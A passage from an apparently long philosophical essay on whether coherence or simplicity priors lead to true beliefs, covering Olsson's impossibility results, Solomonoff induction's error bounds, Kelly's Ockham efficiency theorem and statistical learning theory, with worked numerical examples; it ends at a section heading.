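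Olsson's proof generalizes this reversal. When both witnesses say the same thing, a coherence formula's score depends only on the prior, h. Suppose the formula gives different scores to two priors below one half. The low point of the curve moves toward zero as r falls and toward one half as r rises, so Olsson can choose an r that puts both priors on the falling side or both on the rising side. One of these choices makes the less coherent agreement more probable. He extends the argument to higher priors and concludes that no formula can both distinguish between agreements of this kind and be truth-conducive. The overlap measure avoids the reversal only because it scores every perfect agreement as 1.

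One could object that other things aren't equal in Olsson's case, because the claims have different priors. Olsson answers that the prior can't be separated from coherence, since Shogenji's measure for two identical claims is 1/h, where h is the prior of each claim. Even if this answer fails, the objection doesn't apply to S and T, which both have a prior of 0.05.

### Ways around the results

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. They divide the boost in confidence that a set gets from the reports by the boost it would get if all its claims were equivalent. One set counts as at least as coherent as another only if this ratio is at least as high at every level of reliability. This leaves S and T unranked, which seems reasonable. Symptoms that all point to one disease are clearly more coherent than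 symptoms that rarely occur together, but many sets of claims have no such obvious order.

But the restriction comes close to making coherence truth-conducive by definition. Olsson notes that it also doesn't achieve what Lewis wanted, which was for enough coherence to make the claims highly probable even when their sources are only slightly reliable.

Other philosophers want to hold more things equal. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that some plausible conditions of this kind avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. Huemer would require each claim in one set to have the same prior as its counterpart in the other, and says the theorem then no longer follows. His requirement does rule out the comparison between S and T. If the claims within each set are equally probable, those in S have priors of 0.25 and those in T about 0.42. With three claims,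 algebra shows that the order can never reverse under Huemer's condition.

With four claims, however, which set is more likely to be entirely true can depend on x. Suppose the prior probabilities that zero, one, two, three and four claims are false are (0.05, 0.12, 0.01, 0.82, 0) for one set and (0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.05, 0.35) for another. Each claim in either set can have a prior of 0.35, so Huemer's condition holds. The probability that all four claims are true is 0.795 for the first set and 0.832 for the second at x = 0.1, but 0.233 and 0.219 at x = 0.5. Requiring the sets to match in more ways might rule out such reversals, but eventually the sets would have little room to differ in coherence.

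A more promising reply is that coherence is evidence about the sources. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, ask whether more coherent reports make the sources more likely to be reliable. In Olsson's two-witness case they do, if coherence is measured by Shogenji's formula. When r is 0.1, agreement on "Smith did it" raises the probability that a given witness is reliable to 0.17, while agreement on "Smith, Jones or Brown did it" raises it to only 0.12. When r is 0.5, the figures are 0.85 and 0.68. The more specific agreement raises this probability more at every r between 0 and 1, even where it leaves the claim itself less probable. This explains much of the appeal of Lewis's example, since a striking coincidence between two strangers' reports makes us think they both saw something. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later proof by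 Stefan Schubert that no measure of coherence tracks reliability in every case.

Coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, also described in the encyclopedia, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one on almost all the established measures. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes a new measure that tracks the truth better than its rivals, and suggests that coherence is probably the best guide when direct evidence is missing. These findings are compatible with the impossibility results, which rule out only a guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable. How far to trust the tendency depends on whether a case resembles the simulated ones, and cases involving forged evidence probably don't resemble them.

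Agreement is evidence of truth when the sources are independent and each has some reliability, but the claims alone don't show whether either condition holds. Suppose three guards watch the diamond on three monitors, and all report that it is there. If one cable feeds all three monitors, a replay on that cable will fool every guard, so the second and third reports add almost nothing about whether the picture is live. A fourth guard who unlocks the vault and looks at the pedestal would add more evidence than another dozen watching the monitors. The same worry applies to methods that score a language model's answers by how well they fit together, because all the answers come from one network.

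## What does a simplicity prior guarantee about prediction?

Coherence alone guarantees very little about truth. A simplicity prior guarantees a mathematical limit on how badly its user can predict, but it does not guarantee that the hypotheses behind those predictions are true.

The guarantee goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who published the basic ideas in a 1960 report and developed them in a two-part paper in 1964. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that avoided the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every computer program as a hypothesis.

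### Predicting with every program at once

The data are a sequence of bits, and the task is to give a probability for the next one. Each program that prints bits is a hypothesis about the whole sequence, and a program L bits long has the usual weight of 2⁻ᴸ. As the data come in, the learner drops every program whose output conflicts with them. Let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the sequence x. After seeing x, the learner gives a probability of M(x1)/M(x) that the next bit is a 1, which is the share of the surviving weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

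Suppose the language had only three programs. A three-bit program prints 1s forever, a four-bit program alternates 1 and 0, and a five-bit program repeats 110. Their weights are 4/32, 2/32 and 1/32. All three start with a 1. The first and third, which have 5/32 of the total 7/32, continue with another 1, so the probability of a second 1 is 5/7, or about 0.71. A second 1 rules out the alternating program and raises the probability of a third 1 to 4/5. After a third 1, only the shortest program is left.

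Random data may seem to have no place here, since each program prints a definite sequence. But some programs simply copy. If c bits are enough to tell the machine to print whatever follows, then those c bits plus any n bits of data make a program that prints the data, with a weight of 2⁻ᶜ times 2⁻ⁿ. A fair coin gives every sequence of n tosses a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so all these programs together act as a single fair-coin hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻ᶜ. The same trick works for any source whose probabilities a program can compute. M is therefore equivalent, up to a constant factor that the figures below ignore, to a mixture of probabilistic sources:

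M(x) = the sum, over all sources ν, of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that the source ν gives to x, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. (Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than one. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, corrects this by rescaling them.)

### The error bound

Suppose that a source μ generates the data and that some program can compute its probabilities. It might be a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, or a weather simulation with random disturbances. Because μ is one of the sources in the mixture, and none of the other terms is negative, every sequence x satisfies

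M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

However long the data get, M gives them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source gives them. Theorists call this property dominance.

Taking logarithms turns this into ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, so the left side is a sum with one term per bit. Averaging over the sequences that μ might produce turns each term into a relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. If μ gives the next 1 a probability of y and M gives it z, the relative entropy is at least 2(y − z)². Adding up over all time gives

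expected total of (y − z)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.347 K(μ)

Solomonoff published this result in 1978. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347, even if the data never end. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of predictions off by at least that much is at most about 1,390. For predictions off by 0.1 or more, the limit is about 34,700. But Poland and Hutter (2005) note in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that the errors need not shrink steadily. A large error can therefore still come very late.

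Mistakes are easier to count if the source is a program that prints a fixed sequence. Suppose the learner always guesses the bit that M makes more probable. Each wrong guess eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it can halve at most 1,000 times, and the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the general result that the number of errors is of the order of the sequence's complexity.

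Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes on a random source. Hutter compares this predictor with M when each guesses 1 with the probability it assigns to 1. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average, M averages fewer than H + √(2EH) additional errors, where H is at most K(μ) ln 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and E is one million, M makes fewer than 38,000 additional errors on average, which is less than 4 percent of E. This percentage approaches zero as E grows.

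All this assumes that a program can compute the source's probabilities. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) quotes a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish, who knew of no reason why nature should be under the same computational restrictions as statisticians. But dominance also gives a result that needs no assumption about nature. A prediction's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On any sequence, M's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than that of any computable predictor with a 1,000-bit program. If some program of that length can predict share prices well, M will eventually do about as well per prediction, even if no program could generate the prices. M may predict them badly if every program does.

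### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies only to predicting the next bit given the previous bits. It doesn't imply that M's weight ends up on a program that describes the world correctly. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that gives the right probabilities, whatever else that program represents. If the data consist only of video, for instance, models A and B of the vault count as the same source.

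The proof also implies nothing about events that the data never include. Its average weights each possible history by its probability under μ. Suppose there is one chance in a million that anyone ever opens the vault and reports whether the diamond is there. M could be completely wrong about that report, and the mistake would add at most a millionth to the expected total, or nothing if nobody could open the vault.

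Supporters of the method know this, and some don't mind. Rathmanner and Hutter write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions matter, not the models behind them. That is reasonable for a forecaster whose clients will observe everything they care about. But the vault's owner cares about a diamond she can't see, and a robbery harms her even if every frame of the video matches the forecast. She might discover the loss when she tries to sell the stone, and that observation would count toward the total, but the prediction would come too late to help her.

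### Picking a single model

Solomonoff's method uses every hypothesis the data haven't ruled out, but people usually choose one model. The two-part minimum description length rule picks the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and to encode the data using it. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a suitable penalty against overfitting is, in the abstract, a search for such a hypothesis.

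They proved that the chosen model's predictions also converge on those of the true source, provided that the true source is among the candidates. But the limit on the total squared error is far weaker than the mixture's. If w is the true source's prior weight, the limit is proportional to ln(1/w) for the mixture and to 1/w for the single-model rule. When w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 347 for the mixture and a number with more than 300 digits for the single-model rule.

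A variant of one of their examples shows how the rule can do so badly. A lamp is on every day, and 1,024 hypotheses about it have nearly equal weights, so each has a code length of about ten bits. The true hypothesis is that the lamp stays on forever. Each of the others has it going out for good on a different day, from day 1 to day 1,023. Every hypothesis not yet ruled out fits the data perfectly, so the rule picks the one with the largest weight. If the weights are very slightly larger for earlier failures, the rule predicts every morning that the lamp will go out that day, and it is wrong 1,023 days in a row. The mixture gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024 on day 1, and this rises to only one half by day 1,023, so its squared errors add up to about 0.64.

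In another example from Poland and Hutter, the true source is a fair coin and the rivals are coins with ever smaller biases. The total error again grows in proportion to 1/w, but they consider this slow convergence tolerable in practice because each error is small and keeps shrinking.

The rule can also predict well while it keeps selecting a false model. Poland and Hutter describe a sequence of all 0s and two hypotheses about it. The true hypothesis, that every bit is 0, has a prior weight of 1/8. The false one gives bit t a probability of 2⁻ᵗ of being a 1. If the false hypothesis has the remaining weight of 7/8, the rule always selects it, because it gives an endless run of 0s a probability of about 0.29, and 7/8 of 0.29 is about twice the true hypothesis's 1/8. By the twentieth bit, the false hypothesis gives a 1 a probability of only about one in a million, so its predictions are almost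 perfect. More data can't correct the choice, because the two hypotheses' predictions become more and more alike.

When the hypotheses keep making different predictions, the rule finds the true one. For example, if each candidate is a coin with a different bias, an earlier result by Andrew Barron implies that the rule will settle on the right coin with probability one. The true source must again be among the candidates. If it isn't, the rule can fail dramatically, as Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed in 2004 work cited by Poland and Hutter.

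### The choice of language

If changing the programming language adds 200 bits to the shortest program for μ, the limit on the total squared error rises by about 69, from 347 to 416 in the earlier example. The total is still finite, so two learners using different general-purpose languages will, with probability one, both converge on the true source's predictions and therefore on each other's. Defenders of Solomonoff induction cite this convergence in response to the complaint that simplicity depends on the choice of language.

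Sterkenburg thinks the constant added by changing languages is more of a problem than it sounds. It becomes negligible if people fix their languages before they collect data, but someone who chooses the language after the data are collected can make the constant as large as they like.

Even with the language fixed in advance, a finite bound on total error doesn't limit when the errors come. A misleading language could be designed so that a program for endless 0s takes 200 bits. A sequence that switches from 0s to 1s after a thousand places takes one bit, one that switches after a million places takes two, and so on through 199 such sequences, with the switches as far apart as the designer likes. Suppose the actual data are all 0s. At each of the 199 places, the hypothesis that the switch comes now has about half of the remaining weight, so the learner gives it about even odds and is badly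 wrong. These errors add up to a total squared error of about 50, within the bound of about 69 that 200 bits allow. The learner will eventually predict 0s with confidence, but that may take longer than a human lifetime.

No sensible person would choose that language, but the bound doesn't explain why. The explanation has to come from experience or from a prior judgment about which patterns are natural.

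### A predictor that no computer can run

Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so no program can carry it out exactly. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any method able to learn the same range of patterns must also be uncomputable. He was arguing against Carnap, whom he took to be looking for a universal learning machine, as Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

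Every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. A program can build this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore never does better on the sequence than a coin toss. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own, so a predictor can fail on a source that is hardly more complex than itself.

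Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, found a partial way around this. No program can compute M(x) exactly, but a program can approach it from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. This estimate never falls as the search continues. But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, which can rise or fall, so a longer search may make the prediction worse.

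Sterkenburg uses a version of Putnam's argument to prove that the predictions can't be approached from below the way M can. If they could, a program could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, write a single 0, and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely often, which the error bound rules out.

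Solomonoff replied that his method, M, can still serve as a "gold standard" for methods that people can run. Such methods might approximate M by limiting how long each program runs, and improve the approximation by raising the limit. Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate M rules out no computable predictor, because each one approximates M under some choice of language and time limit. Any computable approximation also no longer has a guarantee that covers all computable sources, since Putnam's argument applies to it.

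A computable predictor can still have a narrower guarantee, because the proof from dominance works for any list of sources, including a short one. If a predictor mixes 2²⁰ models (about a million) with equal weights and one of them is the true source, its expected total squared error is at most about 6.9. A computer that can run the models can also run the mixture. The proof gives no such limit if the true source is not among the models.

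Sven Neth's 2023 dilemma, as Sterkenburg summarizes it, is that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't say both that a computable approximation solves the problem of uncomputability and that convergence solves the problem of language. Two approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even for a computable source, because each must fail on some computable sequences and they may fail on different ones. Anyone who uses an approximation therefore has to defend their choice of language, or of approximation, on other grounds.

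A defender could answer that the user really believes the ideal prior and uses the approximation only to estimate it. But it is hard to see how an uncomputable prior could be the real belief of a person or machine whose every prediction comes from a computable process. The dilemma is less serious for a user who is willing to give up the claim to be able to learn everything. If two approximations are both mixtures that include the true source, they both converge on it.

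### How much of the work simplicity does

The proof of the error bound assumes nothing about the weights except that the true source has a positive one. Any other positive weights also give a bound of ½ ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. A learner could list all the computable sources, shuffle the first billion, and assign weights by position in the list, and its predictions would still converge on the true ones.

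Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction doesn't vindicate Occam's razor, because dominance makes the method reliable and it isn't clear what a preference for simplicity adds. He supports this with a theorem about another way to define M, in which M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its program is made of fair coin tosses. A given program of L bits then has probability 2⁻ᴸ. If the coin instead lands on 1 in 90 percent of tosses, a program of fifty 1s has a probability of about 0.005 and a program of five 0s has a probability of 0.00001, so the longer program gets far more weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same set of priors as the fair one. A prior that favors short programs on one machine can therefore also be written as a prior that often favors long programs on another.

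Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, meaning that the data come from a source that a program can compute. On this reading, someone who adopts the universal mixture makes a very broad assumption about the process that generates the data, but doesn't assume that the process is simple.

His argument is right about eventual convergence, but the weights still affect how many errors come first. The error bound is about 3.5 for a source with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and 347 for one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The weights can't add up to more than one, so at most 1,024 sources can have a weight as high as 2⁻¹⁰, and every prior has to favor some sources over nearly all the others. A simplicity prior favors sources with short programs, which helps if the sources people meet tend to have short programs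 in the language they use. The error bound can't establish whether they do, because that is a fact about the world.

The same question comes up for neural networks. Sterkenburg discusses 2025 work by Chris Mingard and colleagues on networks that map strings of bits to a single bit. When they set a network's parameters at random, functions whose outputs could be compressed by a standard method came up much more often than others. Mingard and colleagues see a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg grants that the finding may be significant, but doubts that it helps to treat one compression method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. Putnam's argument also applies to a neural network, because it is a computable learner, so there must be computable patterns that it never learns to predict.

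## Does preferring simpler theories lead to the true one?

A learner can satisfy Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors without ever settling on the true theory. But scientists often want to know which theory is true, for example how many causes a disease has or whether a law is linear. When several theories fit the data, they usually prefer the simplest. The philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks this preference needs no further support. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes his claim that it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for ...".

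Arguments that preferring simpler theories leads to the true one soon become circular. A prior that favors simple worlds will favor simple theories whenever the data fit several theories equally well, but this can't show that the world is simple, because the preference was there before the data.

### Why a fair prior doesn't help

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) compares Occam's razor to a broken thermometer. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees gives no information about the temperature, and a rule that always picks the simplest theory likewise gives no information about whether the truth is simple. Bayesians can defend a preference for simple theories by giving them a high prior, but someone could defend a preference for complex theories in the same way.

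A subtler argument seems to avoid this circularity by giving the simple and complex theories equal probability at the start. Suppose detectives know that a man robbed a bank, and that he either acted alone or had one of ten possible accomplices. They give each theory a probability of 1/2, then split the accomplice theory's half equally among the ten suspects, so each gets 1/20. Then they clear nine of the ten. The odds that he acted alone are now 1/2 to 1/20, or 10 to 1, even though the two theories started out equally likely.

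Kelly answers that the advantage came from the prior, which gave "alone" ten times the probability of any particular accomplice. Detectives who treated all eleven possibilities equally would give each a probability of 1/11, and after clearing nine accomplices they would have even odds between "alone" and the one remaining accomplice. Detectives can't give equal probability to the two theories and also to the eleven possibilities, so the result depends on which they choose to treat equally.

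The way instruments record data causes a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory codes green emeralds as 0 and blue ones as 1. If every emerald is green, the record is an endless run of 0s, which a short program can print. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called things "grue" if they are green up to some date and blue afterward, and "bleen" if the reverse. If an instrument recorded grue and bleen instead, green emeralds would produce a record that switches on that date. A prior for short programs would then favor a record that never switches, which would mean that the emeralds change color. Kelly argues that a preference that depends on such conventions could not indicate the truth about emeralds.

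Bruce Edmonds, another skeptic, instead attributes the poor reputation of complicated theories to the way people repair failing ones. They tend to add to a theory rather than start again, so a complicated theory has often already failed several times. On this account, those failures are the reason for distrust, and a theory that was complicated from the beginning deserves no extra suspicion.

### Counting particles

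Kelly thinks simplicity helps people find the truth without indicating where it is. He compares preferring simpler theories to asking for directions in a small town. A resident can send every lost driver to the same highway entrance without knowing where they live, and drivers who ignore her advice may have to turn round and come back.

Kelly's main example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. A scientist has to say what the total will be, without knowing when the last particle will come. Kelly considers only methods that are sure to settle on the right total eventually, whatever it is. A cautious scientist always gives the number of particles seen so far, and so retracts an answer at most once per particle. A bold scientist, after seeing two particles, guesses that there will be a third.

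| What happens | Cautious scientist | Bold scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Two particles so far | "Two" | "Three" |
| Years pass without another | "Two" | "Two" (retraction) |
| A third particle appears | "Three" (retraction) | "Three" (retraction) |
| A fourth particle appears | "Four" (retraction) | "Four" (retraction) |

The bold scientist has to go back to "two" at some point while no new particles are appearing, or she would never reach the truth if no more came. But a third particle can still appear after she goes back. In that case, counting from her guess, she retracts three times and the cautious scientist twice.

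If the third particle had appeared the next morning, though, she would have been right without retracting anything, while the cautious scientist would have retracted once. Kelly claims that the cautious method does better in the worst case, not every time.

### The efficiency theorem

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, state the general result in terms of effects. An effect is anything that may take arbitrarily long to appear but that scientists remember once they have found it. In curve fitting, one effect is that no straight line fits the data, and another is that no parabola does. The first may appear late, because a very flat parabola can look straight even in a fairly large sample. Each theory implies a finite set of effects. A theory's complexity is the largest number of times the correct theory could change as effects accumulate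 one by one until they reach that set.

If there can be any number of effects, every method can be forced to retract its answers any number of times, so comparing overall worst cases is useless. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore compare worst cases separately for each level of complexity. They consider only methods that are sure to reach the truth, and compare each with those that have given the same answers so far. They call a method efficient if none of these others has a smaller maximum number of retractions at any level.

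They prove that, under some technical conditions, a method is efficient exactly when it follows two rules: it never chooses a theory unless that theory is the uniquely simplest one compatible with the data, and it never drops the theory while that remains true. If a method breaks either rule, then at some point another method has a lower worst case at every level of complexity.

The proof generalizes the story of the bold scientist. If no new effects appear for long enough, any convergent method will settle on the simplest theory left. If a new effect then appears, followed by another long period without one, the method will move to the next simplest theory, and so on. Any convergent method can therefore be forced through all the theories in order of complexity, but one that starts with a complex theory must first switch to the simplest. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, players can improve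 their worst case by choosing at random. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that randomizing gives scientists no such advantage here.

Under these rules, a scientist should sometimes wait before choosing a theory. Kelly imagines a machine that emits two kinds of particle. One particle is rattling inside, but nobody can see which kind it is yet. The two possible totals are equally simple, so a scientist who picks one before the particle comes out risks a retraction that she could have avoided by waiting.

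### Where the argument stops

Kelly doesn't think the argument supports every use of Occam's razor. He says it fails for inferring arbitrary computable functions, which is what Solomonoff's learner does.

*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) gives an example that helps explain why. Suppose we know that emeralds are either all green or green up to some date and blue from then on. Someone who says "all green" until a blue one turns up will retract at most once, because the first blue emerald reveals the date. Someone who predicts a change in 2050 may have to retract twice, once when 2050 passes without a blue emerald and again if one turns up later. "All green" is special among these answers because a change remains possible however many green emeralds we find, but the first blue one settles the question.

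Now suppose the colors could follow any computable sequence. Every sequence then always has a rival that the observations haven't ruled out, as "all green" did before. A scientist who predicts endless green and one who predicts colors from the digits of pi may both have to retract any number of times. Counting retractions therefore gives no reason to favor sequences with short programs.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a scientist who prefers simple theories will converge to the truth with as few retractions as possible in the worst case, not that her current theory is probably true. Fitzpatrick objects that people need more than this guarantee when lives depend on a theory. Airline passengers trust aerodynamics, although infinitely many other theories fit all the data so far and make different predictions about tomorrow's flight. According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly thinks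 scientists must believe their theories to be efficient, because those who treat them as mere conjectures will settle on the truth later or never. This may be a good reason for a scientist to believe a theory, but it does not show how likely the plane is to stay in the air.

The guarantee of convergence also requires data that would eventually rule out the false theories. If two theories agree about everything anyone will ever observe, no method can be sure of reaching the true one, and Kelly accepts that his argument can't be used to choose between them. Models A and B of the vault are such a pair as long as the video is the only evidence.

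### Random data

In the particle example, an observation can rule out a theory conclusively, but random data usually can't, since even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) therefore allows a small chance of error. It calls a hypothesis verifiable if, for any limit on that chance, some method stays within the limit and, as data accumulate, becomes almost certain to accept the hypothesis if and only if it is true. "The coin is biased" is verifiable in this sense, because enough tosses will expose any particular bias. "The coin is exactly fair" isn't, because the coin could always have a bias too small for the tosses so far to reveal.

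Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, use the same asymmetry to define simplicity. One theory is simpler than another if the two are incompatible and, when the first is true, the data will never refute the second. By this definition, "the coin is fair" is simpler than "the coin is biased", because tosses of a fair coin never rule out a tiny bias.

Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* extends the argument to statistics by replacing retractions with drops in a method's chance of giving the true answer as the sample grows. Genin proves that, for typical problems, some methods keep every such drop as small as you like, and that all of these methods must satisfy a probabilistic version of Occam's razor.

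The coin example shows why. Suppose a method has a 90 percent chance of answering "biased" after ten tosses of a fair coin. If the coin instead has a tiny bias, the chance is almost the same, and the answer is true. But the method must eventually converge to "fair" when the coin is fair, so at some larger sample size it has, say, a 99 percent chance of answering "fair". If the bias is tiny enough, the chance is nearly the same for the biased coin. The larger sample has then lowered the chance of a true answer about the biased coin from about 90 percent to about 1 percent.

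Milder drops occur in ordinary statistics. Genin's abstract describes a drug trial with 100 patients that has a better than 50 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, followed by a replication with 150 patients that has only a 40 percent chance. Researchers have found this kind of drop in standard tests of proportions.

### Choosing from a small class

The goal of statistical learning theory is accurate prediction, and its guarantees hold for samples of a specific size. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses the theory to argue for simplicity in learning classifiers, which are rules that sort things into two groups. For example, a classifier might pick out the sea bass in underwater pictures.

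The true risk of a classifier is the probability that it gets a new picture wrong. Its empirical error is the share of pictures it gets wrong in a sample people have already labeled. The theory assumes that old and new pictures come independently from the same source, but nothing else about the source.

For a classifier chosen in advance, the empirical error approaches the true risk as the sample grows. But when a learner searches through many classifiers for the one with the lowest empirical error, that error may be far below the classifier's true risk. If a million classifiers guess at random on a sample of twenty pictures, each has about one chance in a million of getting all twenty right. There is then a better than even chance that at least one has an empirical error of zero, although its true risk is one half. A class of classifiers has uniform convergence if a large enough sample will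 probably bring the empirical error close to the true risk for every classifier in the class at once, whatever source the data come from.

Whether a class has this property depends on how many different patterns its members can fit. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured this by the size of the largest set of pictures that the class can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. Rules of the form "a fish longer than x is a sea bass" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single fish either label but can't call the shorter of two fish a bass without also calling the longer one a bass. Rules that pick out the fish between two lengths have a VC dimension of 2, because they can't select the shortest and longest of three fish without the middle one.

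The number of adjustable parameters matches the VC dimension in both examples, but it doesn't always. The sine curves sin(ax) have one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a wave of the right frequency can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points.

The central theorem of the field is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The same condition determines whether a learner can be sure of probably finding a classifier almost as good as the best in the class. If d is the VC dimension, m is the number of pictures and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading, the gap between empirical error and true risk is at most a constant times

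√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

With δ at 5 percent, a class with a VC dimension of 100 needs about eight times as many pictures as one with a VC dimension of 10 for the same guarantee.

Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants these guarantees has to use a simple class, meaning one with a low VC dimension. People who want to predict well have reason to want the guarantees, so they have reason to prefer simple classes. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple, because the theorem holds for every source. If the true pattern is too complicated for any rule in the class, the learner's empirical error will probably be high, which is a useful warning.

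*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that this and other appeals to Occam's razor rely on a vague word, "simplicity." That criticism is fair for many of them, but VC dimension has an exact definition and doesn't depend on how people describe the classifiers.

A more serious difficulty is that VC dimension measures classes of theories, not single theories. A class of ten extremely convoluted classifiers has a VC dimension of at most 3, and the guarantees for it are as good as for a class of ten short ones. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental" to results of this kind. Limiting the length of hypotheses helps because few hypotheses are short, and any equally small collection would work as well.

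### No free lunch

A learner that finds the best classifier in a class may still predict badly, because every classifier in that class may be bad. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no choice of class removes this risk, since every learner does badly on some data sources where another learner does well.

Suppose a learner has fitted its sample perfectly and must now label three new pictures, each with one of two possible labels. There are eight ways to label them. If all eight are equally likely to be correct, any prediction gets an average of 1.5 labels right, whether it comes from the simplest rule that fits the sample or the most convoluted. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded more generally that for every domain in which the simpler classifier is more accurate, there is another in which it is less accurate, so no argument can show that simplicity is better everywhere.

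Sterkenburg agrees that the theorems rule out any assumption-free justification for preferring simplicity. But people always start with some beliefs about a problem, and he thinks learning theory gives them a reason to express those beliefs in as simple a class of classifiers as they reasonably can. The word "reasonably" matters because the simplest class contains a single classifier, which leaves nothing to learn. Someone who knows little about a subject may have no good reason to accept any class small enough for learning theory's guarantees to be useful.

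### Trading fit for simplicity

Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, extends the argument to learners who need a large class. Before seeing the data, the learner divides the large class into a sequence of smaller ones, such as polynomials of degree one, two and so on. Each smaller class gets a penalty that rises with its VC dimension, and the learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of empirical error and penalty. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called this method structural risk minimization.

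Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before it, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the learner weights them equally and δ is 5 percent, the penalty for the nth class is √((n + ln 100 + ln 20)/m), again leaving out a constant. If the best classifier in class 10 gets 8 percent of the sample wrong and the best in class 60 gets 5 percent wrong, then with 10,000 pictures the error plus the penalty is 0.122 for class 10 and 0.132 for class 60. The learner picks the simpler class even though it fits less well. With 100,000 pictures and the same errors, the totals are 0.093 and 0.076, so it picks the more complex one.

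One objection is that this works well only if the early classes contain good classifiers, so the learner has assumed a simple world after all. The philosopher John Norton similarly argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject.

Sterkenburg replies that the method is worth using even for someone who doesn't believe the early classes are good. In the example, a learner that searched class 100 with no penalty would have a guarantee with an error term proportional to √(103/m). The penalized learner has a stronger guarantee if the best classifier is in the first 95 classes. Its error term is a little over half as large if the best classifier first appears in class 25, and only about 2 percent larger if it first appears in class 100. Preferring simple classes can therefore strengthen the guarantee much more than it can weaken it.

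That helps little if the guarantee for class 100 was too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg adds that the learner will probably be able to tell whether the sequence was a lucky choice. A low empirical error in an early class suggests that it was. If the error there is high, or if the method picks one of the last classes, the learner should start again with a different sequence.

This answers the charge of circularity, because the reason for applying a penalty doesn't depend on the truth being simple. But the argument doesn't determine which classifiers belong in the small classes. Someone could fill them with convoluted rules before seeing the data and get the same kind of guarantee. In one version of the method, each class has a single member, and the penalty depends only on weights that the user chooses. As with Solomonoff's bound, any weights fixed in advance give a valid guarantee, whether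 or not they favor simplicity. Learning theory therefore supports committing to some order of preference, but it doesn't show that the order should follow description length.

Sterkenburg also leaves open how far the argument applies to deep neural networks. Many of them belong to enormous classes of models, yet predict new cases well without an explicit penalty for complexity.

Even where the argument applies, it shows only that the risk of error is low on new cases from the same source. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a model that accurately predicts cancer rates from the number of ashtrays in people's homes. The model could be completely wrong about the effect of banning ashtrays. To predict that, it would have to represent what causes cancer.

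### The best predictor or the true model

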